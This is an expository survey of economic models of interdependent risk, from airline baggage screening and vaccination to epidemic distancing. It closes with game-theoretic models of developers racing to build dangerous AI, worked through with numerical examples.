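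The result resembles that of competitive pressure, but the airlines needn't be competing. An actor could become careless just because it expects a disaster from somewhere else. Heal and Kunreuther think that a culture of risk-taking can spread through a company in this way. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, brought down Barings, a British bank. A division that knows another could do the same has less reason to manage its own risks carefully.

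### When care by others replaces one's own

Screening works only against an airline's own mistakes. Protection that works against danger from any source can have the opposite effect, as in Heal and Kunreuther's model of vaccination. Here *p* is the chance of catching a disease from the environment, and *q* is the chance of catching it from an unvaccinated neighbour. With the same numbers, a vaccine is worth 200 to someone whose neighbour is vaccinated and 280 to someone whose neighbour isn't. If the vaccine costs 220, one of the two will get vaccinated and the other won't.

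Economists call these choices strategic substitutes because more care by others makes one's own care less worthwhile. The effect is the opposite for the airlines, so their choices are strategic complements.

Protection against a catastrophe can be of either kind. Containment at a laboratory resembles baggage screening because it stops only that laboratory's leaks. A shelter resembles the vaccine because it protects its owner no matter who caused the disaster. An actor surrounded by reckless neighbours therefore has reason to spend less on containment and more on shelter. Spending less on containment puts the neighbours in more danger, and the shelter does not protect them.

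One firm's research can also substitute for another's. If a firm has a 20% chance of finding a solution that it values at 1,000, trying is worth 200. If another firm has the same chance and would share its solution, trying is worth only 160, because the first firm's effort adds nothing when the other firm succeeds. This is a best-shot good with uncertain success, so firms may do too little research on a vaccine or a safety technique. Heal and Kunreuther show that an advantage for the first firm to succeed, such as a patent, restores some of the incentive.

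In *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) model computer users who choose between protection, which contributes to everyone's security, and self-insurance, such as data backups, which reduces only the buyer's own loss.

Suppose that in their weakest-link game the expected loss is 200, full protection costs 100 and full self-insurance costs 150. Everyone does best if they all protect fully. But if one user provides less than half of full protection, the others do better by insuring themselves, and common protection collapses. This is more likely in a large group. If each of 100 users has a 1% chance of dropping out, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Common protection could also collapse if governments that can shelter their own leaders lose interest in preventing the disaster.

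### Sending the attacker elsewhere

In the weakest-target game of Grossklags and colleagues, an attacker strikes whoever has the least protection and leaves everyone else unharmed. Each player wants slightly more protection than the least protected player, so spending escalates. But once everyone has the maximum, the attacker can strike them all, and each player would rather save the money. No fixed level of protection is therefore stable, and in equilibrium the players choose their levels at random.

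Suppose an expected loss of 200 falls on the weakest of ten players, and self-insurance costs each player 100. In equilibrium, each player's average cost is no lower than the cost of self-insurance, so the ten together bear a cost of 1,000. A planner who could direct them all would leave one player insured but unprotected and give the other nine a tiny amount of protection, for a total cost of little more than 100. The players bear nearly 900 more than this because they compete to avoid being the weakest.

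The planner's solution works only if the victim can recover, as a computer can when it is restored from backups. No government could offer its population as the target of a biological attack, and the attack could also spread beyond that population.

Grossklags and colleagues also consider a version in which full protection defeats the attacker. Full protection by everyone is then an equilibrium, provided it costs no player more than self-insurance, so a single player with unusually expensive protection is enough to prevent this equilibrium.

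Heal and Kunreuther assume that terrorists turn to airlines that don't screen as other airlines improve their security. This gives the remaining airlines more reason to screen, which should make it easier to tip the whole industry into screening. At first, however, much of the danger only shifts to the airlines that have yet to act.

### Risks that teach later generations

In the models so far, one actor's risk-taking can only hurt other people or leave them unaffected. But people can also learn from a risk that someone else takes. *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) models successive generations that don't know whether a new technology is dangerous.

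Each generation lives for two periods and decides when young whether to use the technology. Using it brings a private benefit *s*. In a good world the technology never causes a catastrophe. In a bad world each use has a chance λ of causing one, and each of the two generations then alive loses 1 if it happens. Every use without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the world is good. If a catastrophe occurs, everyone learns that the world is bad and later generations stop using the technology.

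When a young generation decides how much risk to take, it ignores the harm that a catastrophe would do to the old, which pushes it to take more risk than is best for society. It also ignores the value of its experience to generations not yet born, which pushes it to take less.

If *s* is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, a generation that considers only the current period goes ahead when the chance of a bad world is at most 20%. Generations that look further ahead must guess what their successors will do, so many equilibria are possible. One generation may hold back because a successful trial would encourage the next to take the same risk, when the first would be old and exposed to the danger without any benefit. Another may expect its successor to go ahead regardless and decide to collect the benefit first.

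The table applies Pitsuwan's formulas to these numbers. The discount factor is the weight given to the next period relative to the current one. The other columns show the highest chance of a bad world at which each generation, or a planner who counts all generations, would use the technology.

| Discount factor | Limit in the various equilibria | Planner's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% to 27% | 14% |
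| 0.8 | 14% to 33% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 14% to 36% | 38% |

At 0.5, the generations are too willing to take the risk in every equilibrium. At 0.9, they are too reluctant in every equilibrium, because the planner puts more weight on what later generations would learn. At 0.8, they could settle on the right limit, though nothing ensures that they will.

Giving the old some power makes the young take account of the harm to the old. But if the two groups have equal power, the only equilibria that remain have too little experimentation. Pitsuwan finds that the old should have some power, but less than half.

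The argument for taking more risk depends on later generations surviving to use what earlier ones learned. In Pitsuwan's main model, a catastrophe lasts for one period. If it did ten times as much damage, the planner's limit at a discount factor of 0.9 would fall from 38% to about 5%. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. The model therefore supports cautious trials of technologies whose failures people could survive more strongly than it supports experiments that could cause extinction.

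### Insurance, liability, fines and inspection

Kunreuther and Heal consider several ways to make an actor take account of the danger it creates for its neighbours. An insurer can reward care with a lower premium, but insurers normally pay for their own customer's losses, whoever caused them. If one of the two airlines doesn't screen, the other airline's insurer saves only 180 when its own customer screens, so it can't offer a discount large enough to cover the screening cost of 185. A single insurer for both airlines could require both to screen and take 200 off each premium.

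Insurance relies on pooling many independent risks, as *Catastrophe Futures* (1999) explains, but after a global catastrophe all of an insurer's customers would claim at once. *Managing Catastrophic Risk* (2013) lists catastrophe bonds as a possible remedy. These bonds pass losses from insurers to investors, which helps only if the investors' money survives the disaster.

Liability would make a careless airline pay for the damage to its neighbour. The airline would then count both pL and qL, and would screen at any price up to 300. Kunreuther and Heal object that causes are hard to prove. After Lockerbie, investigators needed months of forensic work to identify the bag that had held the bomb.

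Liability would fail for the largest losses even if everyone knew the cause, because the party responsible could not pay in full. Suppose that screening costs 250 and that an airline responsible for a loss of 1,000 can pay only 300 in damages. Its expected damages without screening are then 30 (0.1 × 300) instead of 100. It will pay at most 230 for screening, so it does not screen. A laboratory or an AI company could be in the same position.

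Fines and subsidies can work before a disaster, so they don't depend on whether anyone could pay for the damage afterwards. In the two-airline example, a fine of just over 5 makes screening worthwhile for an airline whatever the other one does. In the network of ten computers, the fine would have to be about 108. If a fine works, nobody has to pay it, but a subsidy costs the government money each time.

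In *Interdependent Security*, Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag (2002) thought that the US Congress was unlikely to adopt such a tax and that subsidies would worsen the deficit. For catastrophic risk, the right amount would also be hard to estimate, and it should be higher if bystanders are in danger too. A government can't fine a laboratory in another country.

An industry can sometimes regulate itself. Heal and colleagues suggest that the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, could tell its members to refuse transferred bags from airlines that don't meet its security rules. This would put pressure on an airline that needs the others' business, but a similar measure would have little effect on a developer or laboratory that could operate without its peers.

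Heal and colleagues prefer a mix of legal standards, insurance and private inspection. Insurers would hire inspectors, and firms that passed would pay lower premiums. Regulators could then focus their audits on the riskiest firms. Trials with chemical plants in Delaware and Pennsylvania gave encouraging results.

Insurers have reason to insist on strict inspections because they would have to pay for an accident. But they have little reason to care about losses larger than the amount that would bankrupt them, so for the largest risks a government would have to set the standard and check the inspectors itself.

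## Epidemic models: when one person's risk adds to or replaces another's

In Heal and Kunreuther's vaccination model, an unvaccinated person can infect one neighbour, who infects no one else. In a real epidemic, the neighbour can infect other people, so one infection may lead to many. But people who recover usually become immune for a while, which slows the spread. A person who risks infection may therefore add to everyone's danger, or may only catch a disease that someone else would otherwise have caught.

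### How an epidemic grows and ends

Most economic models of epidemics build on the SIR model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It divides the population into people who are susceptible to the disease, people who are infected and can pass it on, and people who have recovered and are immune. If S and I are the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected, then each week

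new infections = β × S × I

recoveries = γ × I

Here β measures how easily the disease spreads, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. The basic reproduction number, R₀ = β/γ, is the number of people one infected person would infect if everyone else were susceptible. Early estimates of R₀ for Covid-19 were around 2.5.

As more people recover, more of an infected person's contacts are with people who are already immune. The average number of people that each infected person infects, called the effective reproduction number, falls to R₀ × S. If R₀ is 2.5, it falls to 1.75 when 30% of people are immune and to 1 when 60% are. Beyond that point infections decline even if everyone behaves normally. This is herd immunity, and the share of people who must be immune to reach it is

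1 − 1/R₀

An epidemic continues past this threshold because people who are already infected go on to infect others. If nobody changed their behaviour, a disease with an R₀ of 2.5 would eventually infect about 89% of the population. Without a vaccine or eradication, caution can reduce this to 60% at most, preventing an average of 0.29 infections per person. Reluga (2010), in *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic*, found a similar limit in a model where people choose how much to distance themselves. Without a vaccine, distancing never saved them more than 30% of the cost of an infection.

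### People who choose their contacts

The original SIR model treats the transmission rate β as fixed, but people see fewer friends and avoid crowded shops when a dangerous disease is spreading. Economists therefore let people in the model choose how active to be. A susceptible person weighs the pleasure or income from a little more activity against the added chance of infection multiplied by the harm from being infected.

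Bethune and Korinek (2020), in *Covid-19 Infection Externalities*, applied this idea to the United States at the start of the pandemic. Susceptible people in their model cut activities that involve physical contact to 65% of the normal level when 1% of the population is infected, and to 25% when 5% is infected. Infected people who know their status and care only about themselves have nothing more to fear from contact, so they carry on as normal.

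For a slightly different model, Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nash epidemics*, found an exact formula for how people behave in a Nash equilibrium:

k = R₀ − (α × s / 2) × i

Here *k* is what the reproduction number would be, given people's current behaviour, if everyone were susceptible. *i* is the share of people currently infected, α is the cost of an infection relative to that of distancing, and *s* is the share of people who never catch the disease. The gap between R₀ and *k* measures how much people are distancing. It is proportional to *i*, so distancing doubles when the share of people infected doubles.

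In this model no more than 1/R₀ of the population escapes infection, or 40% if R₀ is 2.5. When infection is very harmful, people's caution brings the share who escape close to this limit, and doubling the harm roughly halves the number of infections beyond the herd immunity threshold. Schnyder and colleagues describe selfish behaviour as "relatively close" to the best a government could achieve, but they don't calculate that best outcome. They also set aside the possibility of an early vaccine, which matters a great deal.

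### What one more infection costs

Bethune and Korinek compare selfish behaviour with the choices of a planner who wants the best outcome for everyone. With 1% of the population infected, people act as if one more infection costs about $80,000, which is what it costs the person who catches the disease. The planner puts the cost at about $286,000.

The private figure mostly reflects the risk of death. From death rates by age and the amounts that people pay to avoid small risks, Bethune and Korinek value the average infected American's expected loss of life at about $50,000, before allowing for crowded hospitals. The planner's figure is higher for several reasons:

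- An infected person can infect others, who can infect others in turn.
- Each additional patient makes care worse for the rest when hospitals are crowded.
- The planner isolates infected people, and isolation is costly for them.

The $80,000 figure comes from a scenario where everyone follows their own interests, and the $286,000 figure from one where the planner is already stamping out the disease. Because of the cost of isolation, the $206,000 gap between them is not exactly the harm an infected person does to others in an unregulated epidemic.

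In the unregulated epidemic, when nobody is immune yet, vaccinating one more person is worth $26,000 to that person and $430,000 to society. If the planner is instead quickly eradicating the disease by isolating infected people, the benefit to society falls to $40, because the vaccinated person would probably never have been exposed to the virus.

The planner can isolate infected people only if tests can find them. Otherwise, measures have to apply to everyone equally, and the social cost of an infection rises to $586,000 according to the paper's abstract, or $576,000 in its main text. The planner still eradicates the disease, but at first has to cut everyone's contact to about a quarter of normal. Economic output falls by 17%, compared with 0.5% when the planner can isolate only the infected. Much of the cost of an infection therefore comes from having to control the disease without knowing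 who has it.

Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2020), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, assume that people don't know when they are infected, so everyone who has not yet recovered has some reason to be careful, including people unknowingly spreading the disease. But for a given cost of infection, each person counts only half of the immediate danger from going out. When two people meet, either could infect the other, but a selfish person considers only the chance of catching the disease. People also ignore the later infections that would follow if they caught the disease and passed it on.

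In this model, the pandemic costs the average American $12,700 if people follow their own interests and $8,100 under the best policy. Selfish people become careful only once the risk of infection is noticeable, whereas the best policy cuts social activity by about 40% immediately. By 1 July 2020, 564,000 people in the model have died under selfish behaviour, compared with 5,500 under the best policy and 1,925,000 if nobody changes their behaviour.

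Self-interest therefore prevents most of the deaths in that period, but the best policy would avoid more than a third of the total cost that people would bear if left to act on their own. The policy does so well partly because Farboodi and colleagues assume that a cure will arrive after 18 months on average, which means that many of the infections the policy delays never happen.

### When caution moves an infection to someone else

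If no vaccine is coming, delay may achieve much less. Suppose that a disease with an R₀ of 2.5 spreads among 1,000 people until 60% of them are immune, then stops. (This leaves out the infections beyond the threshold.) The disease will infect 600 people, so each person has a 60% chance of catching it.

If an epidemic will infect 600 of 1,000 people even when one person hides at home until it ends, hiding only shifts the risk. The person who hides avoids 0.6 of an expected infection, and the other 999 together bear 0.6 more. If an infection costs $80,000, hiding is worth up to $48,000 to that person and nothing to the group as a whole. If all 1,000 people spend $20,000 each on hiding for a while and the epidemic then resumes, they lose $20 million and 600 of them still catch the disease.

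Now suppose that everyone will receive a vaccine after 100 people have been infected. The epidemic no longer has to reach 600 infections before it ends, so a person who avoids infection need not be replaced by someone else. If each infected person infects one other and there is time for five more rounds before the vaccine, one careful person prevents six infections, their own and five other people's. In this case, carelessness adds to other people's risk.

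Garibaldi, Moen and Pissarides (2023), in *Static and dynamic inefficiencies in an optimizing model of epidemics*, analyse this difference in full. They call the cautious behaviour a "rat race to shield", in which people compete to be the last to catch the disease. If 60% of people had to become infected, the most efficient method would be to choose them by lottery, but nobody would want to be chosen, so everyone waits for others to provide the immunity that will end the epidemic.

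The model has an R₀ of 2.4, which gives a herd immunity threshold of about 58%. For a disease that kills about 0.8% of those infected, people left to themselves take more than two years to reach the threshold, and about 60% eventually catch the disease. A planner can lower this only to 58.3%, but can save time by having people go out more than they choose to for almost all of the first two years.

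For a disease about a fifth as deadly, the planner wants people to be more careful than they would choose to be. Selfish people take so few precautions that infections go well past the herd immunity threshold. After about 18 months, 72% of people have been infected, compared with 64% under the planner. Caution near the peak of an epidemic can prevent infections even without a vaccine, because it reduces how many people are still spreading the disease when the population reaches herd immunity.

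With a vaccine expected after about 40 weeks, the result for the deadlier disease reverses. The planner wants much more distancing than people choose, because delayed infections may never happen. People left to themselves hardly change their behaviour. The planner is gambling on the vaccine, since about 80% of the population would still be susceptible if none had arrived after nearly four years. Garibaldi and colleagues put the chance of a wait that long at about half a percent.

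Over-shielding also depends on the model's assumptions about hospital crowding and immunity. When Garibaldi and colleagues assume that illness becomes more dangerous as hospitals fill up, the planner has a reason to keep the peak low. In their example, this roughly cancels the planner's reason to speed up the epidemic. They expect over-shielding to be weaker if immunity wears off, because infections today would then do less to protect people later.

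Eradication can also end an epidemic. The planner in Bethune and Korinek's model eradicates the disease without a vaccine, even when nobody knows who is infected. This is easier in their model because only a quarter of the economy depends on physical contact and no travellers bring the virus back from abroad. A government that could not keep the virus out would have to eradicate it repeatedly or eventually let people become immune.

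People who are already isolating themselves may prefer a fast epidemic among everyone else to a slow one, because it would be over sooner. Leeson and Rouanet (2021), in *Externality and COVID-19*, give the example of elderly people with health problems, for whom a week at home is about as burdensome whether 10% or 30% of the population is infectious. This applies only if they can isolate well, since a higher peak would be more dangerous for anyone who depends on visiting carers or might need a hospital bed.

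### When more activity by cautious people lowers transmission

Caution can also harm others by changing whom they meet. The economist Michael Kremer made this argument about AIDS in 1996. If people with few sexual partners withdraw out of caution, those still looking for partners are more likely to meet someone with many partners, who is also more likely to be infected. A little more activity by cautious people could therefore slow the disease.

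Suppose that 10 people have 10 partners a year each, 90 people have one each, and everyone chooses partners at random from the same pool. People with 10 partners are ten times as likely to turn up as someone's partner. Early in an epidemic, the speed of transmission depends on how many partners the average partner has:

(10 × 10² + 90 × 1²) / (10 × 10 + 90 × 1) = 5.7

If the 90 cautious people have two partners each instead of one, the figure falls to 4.9, so the disease spreads about 15% more slowly. If they have five each, it rises to 5.9. In this example, more activity by cautious people slows the spread until they have about 2.4 partners each, and further increases speed it up.

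The argument depends on several conditions:

- The cautious people must start with much less activity than the people they would be meeting, and the increase must be small.
- The groups must mix. If cautious people choose only one another, they don't make the pool any safer for the rest.
- Other people must be looking for a set number of partners, so that a meeting with a cautious person replaces a riskier one.

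The last condition is doubtful for an airborne disease. A cautious person who visits a crowded restaurant doesn't replace an infected customer, and may catch the disease and pass it on. Farboodi and colleagues think a model in which contacts replace one another might suit HIV, but that for Covid-19, more activity by some people raises the number of contacts for everyone.

If the cautious people doubled their number of partners, they would help the others but be more likely to catch the disease themselves. The chance that any one partner was infected would fall by less than half, which would not offset having twice as many partners.

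Kremer also worried that, as a disease becomes common, people who already have many partners may decide that they will probably catch it anyway and stop being careful. This resembles the airline that stops screening bags when another airline does. If cautious people also withdraw, the pool of available partners becomes more dangerous, which gives both groups more reason to continue. The same disease could then settle at a low or a high level, depending on how common it was at the start.

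### Why people relax when others take care

In most of these models, however, people become more careful as infections rise and less careful as they fall. When others take care, fewer people are infected, and going out becomes safer. One person's care is therefore a strategic substitute for another's, as in the vaccination model.

In Bethune and Korinek's figures, susceptible people limit their contact to 25% of normal when 5% of people are infected, but raise it to 65% when 1% are infected. Suppose a public campaign reduces the infected share from 5% to 1%. Susceptible people's risk of infection would fall by 80% if they kept their contact at 25%, but it falls by only about 48% because they raise it. This relaxation offsets two-fifths of the reduction, although people also benefit from going out more.

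This feedback tends to keep the effective reproduction number close to 1. If it rises well above 1, infections increase and people stay at home, and if it falls well below 1, infections decline and people go out again. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, infections therefore decline slowly after the peak, both when people follow their own interests and under the best policy. Even the best policy lets activity gradually return to normal, so relaxing is not always a mistake.

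The same feedback limits the damage from reckless behaviour. If a group holds large parties and infections rise, others become more careful, which prevents some later infections. This is the opposite of competitive pressure, which leads others to take more risk. But the careful people give up work or time with friends, so counting only the additional infections would understate the externality.

### The case for a smaller externality

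Leeson and Rouanet argue that the externalities of Covid-19 are less common and less harmful than most economists suppose. They rely partly on the feedback just described. People who ignore a disease endanger themselves as well as others, and that danger grows as the disease spreads, so they have more reason to be careful. A factory that pollutes a pond, by contrast, saves money by leaving out a filter and has no reason to produce less as the pond gets dirtier. Leeson and Rouanet accept that the growing danger doesn't restrain selfish people who are already infected.

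They also point out that people mostly meet in places that have owners, such as shops and offices. An owner who lets the place become too dangerous loses customers or has to pay workers more, so the owner has reason to require masks or limit crowds. Customers who know the rules and still come in have accepted the remaining risk in return for something they value. On this view, a customer's infection in the shop is a real loss but not an externality.

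Leeson and Rouanet concede that this doesn't cover what happens after the customer leaves, because a shop owner has little reason to care whether a customer later infects someone in another shop. Some owners check temperatures or ask for negative tests, which helps keep out people infected elsewhere, but Leeson and Rouanet call these checks crude and limited. They think infections carried from one place to another may be the only Covid-19 externality that matters much in a market economy.

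This is a large concession, because the chain of infections from one place to the next is the main externality in the SIR model. The argument about owners explains why some of the harm inside shops is already part of a bargain, but it applies much less to the harm that begins when an infected customer goes home.

Finally, they argue that the external cost of a risk to a person can't exceed what it would cost that person to avoid it. Someone who could be perfectly safe in a hazmat suit loses at most the cost of wearing the suit. They conclude that Bethune and Korinek's social cost of $286,000 is almost certainly far too high, since avoiding infection costs a person much less than $80,000.

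The limit is reasonable for one person, but $286,000 is the cost of an infection to everyone it affects. If one infection led 1,000 people to spend an additional $300 each on avoiding the disease, the external cost would be $300,000, even though nobody had spent close to $80,000. The people in Bethune and Korinek's model also already protect themselves until the burden of more distancing would outweigh its benefit. The criticism is stronger if the model leaves out an easy form of protection. People in the model can protect themselves only by reducing contact, so adding a comfortable and effective mask would lower the estimate.

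People who don't know that they are infected still have a selfish reason to be careful, because they fear catching the disease, whereas people who know they are infected don't. But everyone in the model of Farboodi and colleagues is in this position until they recover, and selfish behaviour there still costs $4,600 more per person than the best policy. Unaware carriers also make it harder for owners to protect their customers, because a thermometer at the door won't detect someone without a fever.

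Unavoidable contact is a more serious problem for Leeson and Rouanet's argument. A child who lives with a shopper never agreed to the shop's rules, a care-home resident can't easily refuse help with washing and dressing, and a worker who would lose a home along with a job has a choice only in a narrow sense. For these people, even the least burdensome way to avoid the disease may be worse than the risk of catching it, so the limit on the external cost is the expected harm from the illness itself. Shop owners setting rules for their own customers would take little account of that harm, even though fewer infections among shoppers would protect the people they live with and care for.

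## Models of races to build a dangerous technology

In most epidemic models, one person's recklessness makes others more careful. Developers racing to build a powerful technology may not respond to a rival's recklessness this way, because a developer that slows down to make its system safer could lose the race.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) built one of the first formal models of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, summarizes its assumptions. Several teams compete to build the first AI, and once one succeeds, the others stop. Safety measures reduce a team's chance of being first. Whether a catastrophe follows depends only on how careful the winning team was.

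Suppose that two teams each value winning at 100 and losing at 0. A careful winner has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a winner that cut corners has a 30% chance. If both teams are careful or both cut corners, each wins half the time, but if only one cuts corners, it wins 80% of the time. The table shows one team's expected payoff if a disaster lowers each team's payoff by 20, 100 or 1,000.

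| | Disaster costs 20 | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams are careful | 43 | 35 | −55 |
| Only this team cuts corners | 51 | 30 | −204 |
| Only the rival cuts corners | 13 | −8 | −242 |
| Both teams cut corners | 29 | 5 | −265 |

If a disaster causes a loss of 20, each team does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so they end up with 29 each instead of 43. If the loss is 100, each team does best by copying the other, so both could end up careful or both reckless. If it is 1,000, both teams are careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes a simple race model with an outcome like the first case, in which every participant can rationally cut its safety spending even though this leaves a high risk of global calamity.

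The outcome also depends on who suffers the disaster. Suppose a disaster causes a loss of 20 that only the winner bears, as *Both eyes open* first assumes. A team that cut corners would then impose none of that loss on its rival, but the rival's expected payoff would still fall from 44 to about 18 because it would win less often. Risk that falls only on the winner can therefore still create competitive pressure.

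Danger to the risk-taker can also be a deterrent. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions the argument that armies have rarely used biological weapons because the weapons could infect the side that released them. Most race models assume that a disaster would strike every competitor.

### The least restrained developer

In Polborn's model, every developer produces a working product, and the products compete. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product more powerful, but restrictions looser than some unknown threshold trigger a catastrophe for everyone. Safety depends only on the loosest restrictions any developer chooses, so restraint is a weakest-link good. Unlike the goods that Hirshleifer studied, restraint also lowers a careful developer's chance of winning a prize.

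If developer *i*'s product has power *xᵢ*, its chance of winning is

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

where *N* is the number of developers and α measures how sensitive the contest is to differences in power. If α is 1, a product twice as powerful as its only rival wins two-thirds of the time. If α is 3, it wins eight-ninths of the time.

The danger depends on the developer with the loosest restrictions, so a more careful developer gains no safety from its extra care and loosens its own restrictions to match. In every equilibrium without randomized choices, all developers choose the same restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. The developer most eager to win determines how strict these shared restrictions can be, because it has the most to gain from loosening its own while the others keep theirs.

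Let *v* be the value of the prize to that developer, relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe. Restraint short of complete recklessness can last only if

(N − 1)/N² × αv/(1 + v/N) ≤ survival elasticity

The left side reflects the gain from loosening restrictions a little. The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when restrictions loosen by 1%. If a 1% loosening reduces that chance from 60% to 58.8%, a fall of 2%, the elasticity is 2.

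With a prize value of 1 and a contest sensitivity of 1, the left side is about 0.167 for two developers and 0.133 for five, so it takes less danger to deter five developers than two. With more rivals, a small increase in power is less likely to decide the contest, but each developer would still lose just as much by dying. In Polborn's numerical example, where risk rises in proportion to power, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 14.3% with two developers and 11.8% with five.

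Two developers are strictly the worst number only when the prize is worth less than 1. When it is worth 1, three are as bad as two, and when it is worth 3, three are worse, with a left side of 0.333 compared with 0.300 for two. Polborn considers values below 1 realistic. A developer who valued the prize at 1 would be indifferent between the status quo and a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe, and few people would accept that gamble.

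Even a small prize can lead to extreme risk if the contest is decisive enough. With two developers and a prize worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is 6.7% when α, the decisiveness of the contest, is 3 and 41.7% when it is 30. It is also always an equilibrium for every developer to be completely reckless, since no one can make the group safer by holding back alone.

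Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project that built the first atomic bombs, faced a choice of this kind during the Second World War. Some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the oceans or atmosphere and end human life. Compton at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of that, which amounts to giving the prize a value of zero. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

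Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the main danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. A later hydrogen bomb test produced an explosion two and a half times as large as the designers had calculated, because their model was wrong.

### When the disaster cancels out

In Polborn's model, a worse catastrophe encourages restraint because it makes the prize relatively less valuable. In a draft revised in May 2026, Tan reaches the opposite conclusion about two rivals deciding whether to deploy AGI first.

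Suppose that the first to deploy pays a cost *I* and wins an AI worth *V*, while the other gets nothing. The AI is safe with probability *q*. If it isn't, each rival loses *D*. The expected payoffs are

first to deploy: qV − (1 − q)D − I

second: −(1 − q)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines. It cancels when a rival compares them, so deploying first is better whenever

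V > I/q

Suppose that an AI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and a disaster would cost each of two rivals 1,000. Deploying first is better than coming second if the AI is worth more than 12.5. But when a developer counts its own expected loss from a disaster, deployment is better than having no AI at all only if the AI is worth more than 262.5. For the two rivals together, the threshold is 512.5. Between 12.5 and 262.5, each rival rushes to deploy a technology that it expects to leave it worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a disaster cost each rival 10,000 instead, the lower limit would stay at 12.5 and the upper limit would rise to 2,512.5.

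The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a rival that holds back faces the same chance of disaster as one that deploys, because the other rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. Suppose instead that holding back gives safety research another year, and the other rival then deploys a system with an 85% chance of being safe. Each side's expected loss falls from 200 to 150, and deploying now is better only if the AI is worth at least 75. With a disaster that causes a loss of 10,000, the AI must be worth at least 637.5, so a larger disaster deters deployment again.

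A race can get worse when a developer believes its rival's system is less safe than its own. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 100. This exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the developer would hurry even if the AI had no commercial value. Tan calls this additional incentive a "saviour premium". Two developers can both have it, since each may believe that its own system is safer.

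Tan proposes two remedies. Developers could put down a deposit and lose it if they deployed without a safety certificate. Fully correcting the incentive would take a deposit of 2*D*, which nobody could afford if *D* were the cost of global ruin. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. In the example, the first developer would wait as long as is best for both only if the second received at least about 49% of the prize.

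Inspections can help while a rival is still far from deployment, because the leader can then take its time. But near the end of the race, news that the leader is almost ready may cause the rival to rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing.

Partial cooperation could also speed up deployment. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's payoffs to more than two developers and lets pairs of them make deals. If two labs pool their data and computing power, the value at which they want to deploy their AI stays the same, but the AI reaches it sooner. The deal therefore increases expected damage unless they have to pay a fee for the added risk.

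### When danger slows the race

According to Tan, a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) finds that mutual restraint can last if an AGI disaster would cost more than the advantage of being first is worth. In the example with two teams, raising the cost of a disaster from 20 to 100 has the same effect. Tan attributes the difference between the models to timing, because Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before a race begins, while Tan assumes that the rival is already racing.

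Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that danger can also slow a race that has already begun. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits forever becomes possible only once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety.

Suppose that developing at full speed makes a firm's profits grow at 60% a year and shrinks its rival's at 40% a year, so that if both race, both grow at 20%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

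| Hazard while ahead of safety | Chance of disaster in a year | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 a year | Below 9.5% | Race, since a promise to keep pace with safety wouldn't last |
| 0.1 to 0.3 a year | 9.5% to 26% | Race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 0.3 a year | Above 26% | Keep pace with safety, since always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

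If both firms slow down to keep pace with safety, each gives up half of its 20% growth, so both prefer racing when the hazard is below 0.1. If a leader slows down but its rival never does, the leader gives up half of its 60% growth, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only when the hazard is above 0.3. Between 0.1 and 0.3, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither wants to slow down alone.

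The disaster doesn't cancel out here because the leader's speed determines how far AI gets ahead of safety. The leader can avoid the danger, at least for a while, by slowing down, whereas in Tan's model it can't because its rival is about to deploy. Which model fits real developers better depends on how soon a rival could build something equally dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh's result is less reassuring if AI is already far ahead of safety. The leader may then prefer to race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. But the firms in the model consider only their lost profits, and they would be more willing to slow down if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

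Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a firm sees its rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an agreement can use the delay to build a lead. With the growth rates above and a discount rate of 25% a year, restraint can last if the delay is no longer than about 3.6 years at a hazard of 0.2, or about eight months at a hazard of 0.12.

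Hidden progress matters only at intermediate hazards. When the hazard is below 0.1, restraint fails even if the firms can see all of each other's progress, and when it is above 0.3, restraint can last however long progress stays hidden. Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium at every delay, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal progress before deployment.

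### Uncounted danger and the contest for the prize

A lab may go too fast because it ignores the danger to others or because it wants to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each reason contributes. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff period" that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it is also exposed to the danger at that level for longer.

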